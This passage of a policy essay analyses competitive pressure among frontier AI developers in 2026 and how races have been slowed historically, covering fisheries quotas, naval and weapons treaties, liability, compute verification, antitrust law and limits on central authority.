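- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can report on its safety work. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
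- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. One condition for a multipolar trap is that the competitors share a value. This is usually hard to observe, but here the heads of four competing companies said publicly that they would prefer to go slower.

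Amodei thinks some agreements between developers would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. The law against price-fixing, for example, could also stop two developers from agreeing to release models more slowly. But Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting on common standards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The three later planned their own standards body, without government oversight, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

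This raises the cartel problem again. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses with many small custom models can't. This objection would be decisive against a law that covered every model. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the most advanced level, so the objection depends on whether lawmakers keep to that limit.

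In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leader could gain from freezing everyone's position. But a rule that limited how quickly developers could use their new models for research might disadvantage the leader most, since its models would be the most useful for that work.

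Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic can lead by example only while it also races to build more powerful AI, which pushes others to race too. He thinks the example isn't worth the added racing if even the best practices are still inadequate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether today's best practices are nearly good enough.

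### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of control:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
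- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor from outside checks it too.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord isn't a law, though the companies accepted that Congress might later turn its commitments into one. They promised only to meet regularly to improve their standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method. It also leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

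Letting each company choose its own auditor could recreate the problem with exhaust tests, because an auditor who fails a model could lose the contract to a more lenient competitor. A driver barely notices the harm from one dirty exhaust, but a serious AI accident would hurt the company responsible, which gives AI companies some reason to want a strict auditor. Much of the harm would still fall on other people, though.

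Even a strict auditor wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry. If two companies pass every audit and one then spends three extra months looking for dangers the audit doesn't cover, it still loses three months to its rival.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

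By then several of them had asked for stronger rules. On 30 November Amodei called for a law to let officials block the training or release of dangerous models. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Hassabis backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement to keep humans in control. *AI leaders beg* notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. However, Hashim and colleagues reported that California's government announced proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors.

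### What developers would do without rivals

No company has built advanced AI without rivals, so the best available evidence of how competition affects safety is the difference between what developers offer to do alone and what they would accept if everyone had to do it. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

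Competition is a natural explanation for that gap, but not the only one. Anthropic is treating the 14 days as an experiment and may extend the period. Asking for a strict law also carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to pass one. The company called in June for a way to slow AI development worldwide, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

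Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for months also suggests that rivalry matters. Amodei says the company was several months ahead at the time and used part of that lead to be cautious. A company level with its rivals would have risked falling behind by waiting.

Some of the pressure to release models quickly would remain even without rivals. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, and each month of delay would also send customers worth $500 million to competitors. An extra month of testing then costs $1.5 billion, and only a third of this is due to rivalry. If the company expects the testing to prevent accidents that would cost it $1.2 billion on average, it will test only if it has no rivals. If it expects to save only $800 million, it will release the model without the extra testing either way. Rivalry changes the decision only when the expected savings are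 between $1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Investors, scientific ambition and a wish to cure diseases would push a developer forward even if it had no competitors. Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

### Two rivals that people overestimated

Even if everyone believes there is an AI race, it doesn't follow that everyone has to race. The argument "they are racing, so we must" assumes that the rival really is racing and that hurrying is the best response. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

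The Americans' feared rival in that race was Germany. They didn't know that the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had given up control of the research. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

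It was still reasonable to start the American bomb project, since even a small chance that Nazi Germany would build a bomb could justify it. The decision to continue at full speed is more questionable. By 1945 the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan, and it did not slow down when Germany was no longer a rival.

The missile gap of the late 1950s followed a similar course. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, but by the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The United States then deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, but the American build-up, which began from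 a mistake, probably helped create the race that Americans had feared.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used both cases in *Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (2022) to argue that governments should check claims of an arms race before acting on them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race is risky even if no race exists. Such talk can make safety work seem dispensable and cooperation seem weak, and it can persuade the other side to start racing.

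In May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have let developers submit new models for voluntary government review. He told reporters, "We're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June. Ferguson also describes a political group, supported by Brockman, which argued that AI rules would help China overtake the United States. So people have used the race as an argument against rules both because America is ahead and because it might fall behind, even though a country that is ahead has more room to be careful.

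Two cases of overestimation don't show that rivals are usually weaker than they look. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He argued that superintelligence would give the country that controlled it a decisive military advantage, and that a dictatorship with such an advantage might keep its power permanently. He thought China could still catch up, partly by stealing American technology, so democracies needed a comfortable lead. He argued that this lead would also make AI safer, because being two years ahead, rather than two months, would allow a country to spend several months on a safety problem.

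The last point fits both the race models in which danger is greatest when rivals are close and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. But a lead makes development safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. If the United States treated every month of its lead as a reason to go faster, it would reach the dangerous stage sooner without having done any more safety work.

Rendall and colleagues accept that falling behind is a real danger, but they name two others. A race could start a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. Both countries could also lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter who had built it. They add that at most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the United States.

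They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could push China into racing. But their conclusion is only about China's aims so far, and Chinese developers are only six to twelve months behind, so they can be a threat even without aiming at superintelligence.

How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead depends on how Chinese developers keep up. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind and the United States slows down by three months. If Chinese developers advance mainly through their own research, the lead shrinks to six months. If they advance mainly by copying American models, they slow down too, and the lead stays at nine. In the second case, going faster wouldn't increase the lead either, but better security would. The first Soviet atomic bomb was largely a copy of an American design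 that spies had passed on from the Manhattan Project. Anthropic said it delayed for six weeks partly to protect its models against theft, so such a delay could slow a rival as well as the company itself.

Amodei wants American developers to slow down together while the US government continues to restrict exports to China and seeks a safety agreement with the Chinese government. Export limits could preserve enough of a lead for American developers to slow down without falling behind China, though they may also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is weak evidence of Chinese aims, because even determined rivals want to avoid accidents.

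Better evidence about those aims would help both sides, but it will be harder to get than it was in 1961. Satellites could photograph missile sites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems that way, and that experts often misjudge what a system can do even when they have it in front of them.

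## How traps and races have been ended or slowed

Competitors who want to stop racing need some way to see whether the others have stopped too. Satellites eventually let rival states check on each other's missiles. In a fishing village, leaving from the same harbour at dawn can be enough for fishers to keep track of each other.

### Rules that users make and enforce

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described how some of them avoided the ruin that Hardin predicted. One of her cases is Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked the coast in small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots. The local cooperative then spent about ten years finding rules that worked:

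- Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable spot, spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from the next.
- They draw lots for their starting spots.
- Every day until January, each boat moves one spot east. From January to May, it moves one spot west. Everyone gets an equal chance at the best spots as the fish migrate.

A faster boat no longer gets a fisher a better spot. Enforcement also takes little effort, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and notice an intruder. The others back him up, since they want the same protection when their turn comes.

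From cases that had lasted for generations, Ostrom drew eight design principles:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people contribute in proportion to what they get.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- The monitors are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
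- The government lets them make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger ones.

She rated Alanya's own arrangements as fragile, partly because they set no clear limit on who could fish there.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the principles against 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They found good support for the principles but split three of them in two, for instance separating watching the users from watching the condition of the resource. This is evidence that successful groups tend to follow the principles, but weaker evidence that the principles cause success, because people who already trust each other may find it easier both to appoint monitors and to look after a forest.

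Such rules also exclude people. *Establishing a governance threshold in small-scale fisheries to achieve sustainability* describes barnacle fisheries in Europe. Anyone may gather barnacles in the Basque Country, but in Galicia fishers' associations have exclusive grounds, where they can limit the catch or close an area. Exclusive access gives the associations a good reason to protect their barnacles, but people outside them have to gather elsewhere.

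### Rights that remove the reward for speed

Governments often protect fish by limiting the total catch and closing the season once boats have reached the limit, but this can still cause a race to catch the fish first. Suppose ten identical boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, worth $1,000 a tonne. A bigger engine costs $25,000 and lets a boat catch fish 50% faster. The first owner to buy one catches 143 tonnes instead of 100 and gains about $18,000 after paying for the engine. If the other nine already have bigger engines, the last owner still gains about $6,000 by buying one. So all ten owners buy bigger engines, and the season becomes a third shorter. Each owner still catches 100 tonnes but is $25,000 poorer.

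If each boat instead has its own quota of 100 tonnes, the bigger engine brings in no extra fish. Economists call such quotas catch shares. In *Slowing the race to fish* (*Nature*, 2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether catch shares slow boats down. They matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that had not at the time, and compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each pair.

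Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that boats with catch shares took, on average, about one month longer to land 80% of the catch. Because the comparison fisheries faced many of the same changes in weather and demand, the result suggests that rivalry had caused much of the hurry. But the study wasn't a randomised experiment, and managers may have chosen catch shares where they expected them to work. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species in places where boats also had quotas for more valuable ones. Fishers there may have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave time for the rest.

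The main objection to quotas is about who receives them. Regulators often give them to the boats that caught the most in the past. If a quota is worth $100,000 a year, a boat owner has reason to spend money lobbying for it, so Tullock's contest returns as lobbying instead of a race to fish. *Method to analyse welfare effect of transferable quotas in an open economy* cites several studies that find such waste. In the simulations of *The dual impact of ecology and management on social incentives*, when fishing depleted the stock, quotas helped the most successful fishers, while the less successful did better under a shared limit. The less successful may then leave, so fewer people have access to the fish.

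Regulators can reduce consolidation in fisheries. According to Birkenbach, the Pacific groundfish programme has rules to prevent the kind that occurred in New England. But regulators can divide a catch in advance only because it can be measured by weight. Nobody can divide being first to build a powerful technology in this way, so the closest equivalent is an agreement to share the winnings, like the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues modelled.

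### Battleships and germ weapons

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap thirty large American warships, some old and some still under construction, if the other two made comparable cuts. The three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It fixed the tonnage of their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and halted nearly all battleship construction for ten years.

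The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats and journalists could watch. But it limited each cruiser only to 10,000 tons and did not limit how many a navy could build. The navies soon began competing in cruisers of that size, and the main naval powers did not agree on numbers until 1930. A cruiser's size was also easier to hide than the number built, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments admitted.

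Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The other countries had plenty of warning and could count ships, but they could not make Japan stay. The treaty still saved its members an expensive race for more than a decade.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after one of its scientists,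 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, so watching from outside reveals much less than it does at a shipyard. On-site inspections are contentious too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest drug companies and defence laboratories.

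### Liability

A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause works like Pigou's tax, except that they pay after the harm has happened. Because the law applies to every competitor, a careful company is at less of a disadvantage.

The threat of liability is weak when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans to release a product with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. A $1 billion test would halve that chance, saving society $10 billion on average. But the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so the test would save it only $250 million on average, and it will skip the test.

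In the 1950s American companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million per accident and had the government cover most of that. Companies then built reactors, but the cap meant that they did not face the full cost of a very large accident. Even without a cap, courts could not collect damages after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

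### Promises that depend on other promises

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

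This kind of promise is safe to make because it requires no sacrifice until the others join. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of good intentions. It becomes useful when rivals make matching promises and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

The parties to an agreement also have to decide how many must join before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, like the fish farmer who refuses to sign until the others pay him. Several have never ratified it, and the treaty still has no legal force thirty years later.

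The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only eleven countries to take effect, provided they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries couldn't take over the market. Nearly all production of the original chemicals has since ended. It helped that industry could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, though some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

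An AI agreement could follow the same plan by taking effect once the few leading developers had joined and by denying advanced chips to those that refused. It would be harder to sustain because developers don't yet have a substitute for the advantage of being ahead.

### Mergers

Merging rivals can end a trap, because the merged firm bears the harm they used to do to each other. In Alexander's lake example, a filter costs $300 a month and saves each of the thousand farms $1. If four owners held 250 farms each, a filter would save its owner only $250, so all four would still pollute. If three owners held about 333 each, a filter would save its owner about $333, and all three would run their filters without any agreement.

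American oil producers owned whatever they pumped out of the ground, so neighbours above the same field drilled as fast as they could. This wasted the underground pressure and left behind oil that was too expensive to recover. The remedy is unitisation, in which one operator runs the whole field and the owners share the proceeds. Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap explained in *Oil Field Unitization* (1985) that owners often failed to unitise because each knew more about his own wells than the others did, so they couldn't agree on what share each deserved.

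OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival qualified. A merger of leading developers would also leave customers with fewer suppliers. Oil producers who merge their operations in a single field still have to sell at the world price, whereas a merged AI company might set its own prices.

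### Checking limits on computing power

Like building a battleship, training one of the largest AI models takes a lot of physical resources, including thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites research suggesting that inspectors could detect and measure this computing power, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

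In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers train AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the records. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If the run uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%.

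Sampling therefore works best against large training runs, which are also the most worrying. It can't detect chips a company never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. As methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model on fewer chips, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models.

How companies use their chips can matter as much as how many chips there are. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. But Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable, and some research does both. A company could meet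 its quota by relabelling projects. The distinction between training models and using them is also becoming less helpful, because a company can use its existing models to design the next one.

A common rule that slows every company equally keeps their order the same, so a company can still improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up, as Gan points out in the model of three companies. Inspectors therefore have to find violations early enough for the others to respond. For agreements between the United States and China, Fudenberg and Koh mention that some researchers propose a harsher response, in which each country threatens to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. That might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a conflict.

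### The antitrust objection

An agreement to slow down can look like a cartel to competition lawyers. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause the same way.

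Courts may not accept safety as a defence under antitrust law. When an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead adds that commitments, notices, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but also help prove that an agreement exists. A company faces little legal risk if it pauses on its own, but he argues that this would not achieve much.

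On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, largely through public replies to the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports that they don't object to each company slowing down independently. Public replies are weak evidence of a binding deal, but even a weak case can make companies more cautious about talking to each other.

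Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he gets suspicious when companies request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption would let the established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

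Critics also doubt that companies need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, and cited a 2014 policy that lets rivals share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two companies could probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but they would have much less protection if they agreed to delay their next models by six months.

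Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. If companies abuse guidance, it is easier to withdraw than a law. But guidance would not fully protect companies, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue.

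A law requiring every developer to stop at a given level of danger would avoid most of this problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Outsiders could also read and debate the terms before they took effect. David Sacks's objection about the cost of compliance would still apply if the law covered smaller developers.

### Central authority and its price

A government can make everyone stop at once, which users, companies and treaty members often struggle to do. It can tax pollution, fine the owner who refuses to filter, and protect people who had no part in the agreement. Bostrom's singleton would have this power over the whole world.

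The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why such a power may both protect people and exploit them. Roving bandits take everything they find, because the next bandit will steal whatever they leave. People then have no reason to produce. A bandit who takes control of an area and keeps the others out has a reason to take less, because he can take more next year.

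Suppose people would produce 100 if they kept everything, and produce one unit less for each percentage point the ruler takes. If he takes a share *t*, he collects

100 · *t* · (1 − *t*)

His revenue is highest when *t* is one half. People then produce 50, of which he takes 25 and they keep 25. They are much better off than under the roving bandits, who left them almost nothing, but they have only a quarter of what they could have had. A ruling group that itself earned at least half of all income would take nothing extra in this example, because it would lose more from lower production than it gained. This is an argument for giving power to a broad majority.

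The ruler shows restraint only as long as it needs people to produce. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about institutions that no longer need people therefore applies especially to an authority strong enough to end every race.

Central control can also fail without greed. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957. Villagers lost authority over the nearby woods they had looked after. The state had too few officials to guard the trees, and many people cut what they could. The government began returning forests to local control in the late 1970s.

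One way to reduce the danger is to give the authority a narrow power that others can check. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill of this kind in October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has its own reasons to want such limits, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

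The bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Like the garages that test exhausts, evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator assign evaluators to developers would remove that reason. The bill would also do little to slow a race in its early stages, because the government could act only once a danger was imminent.
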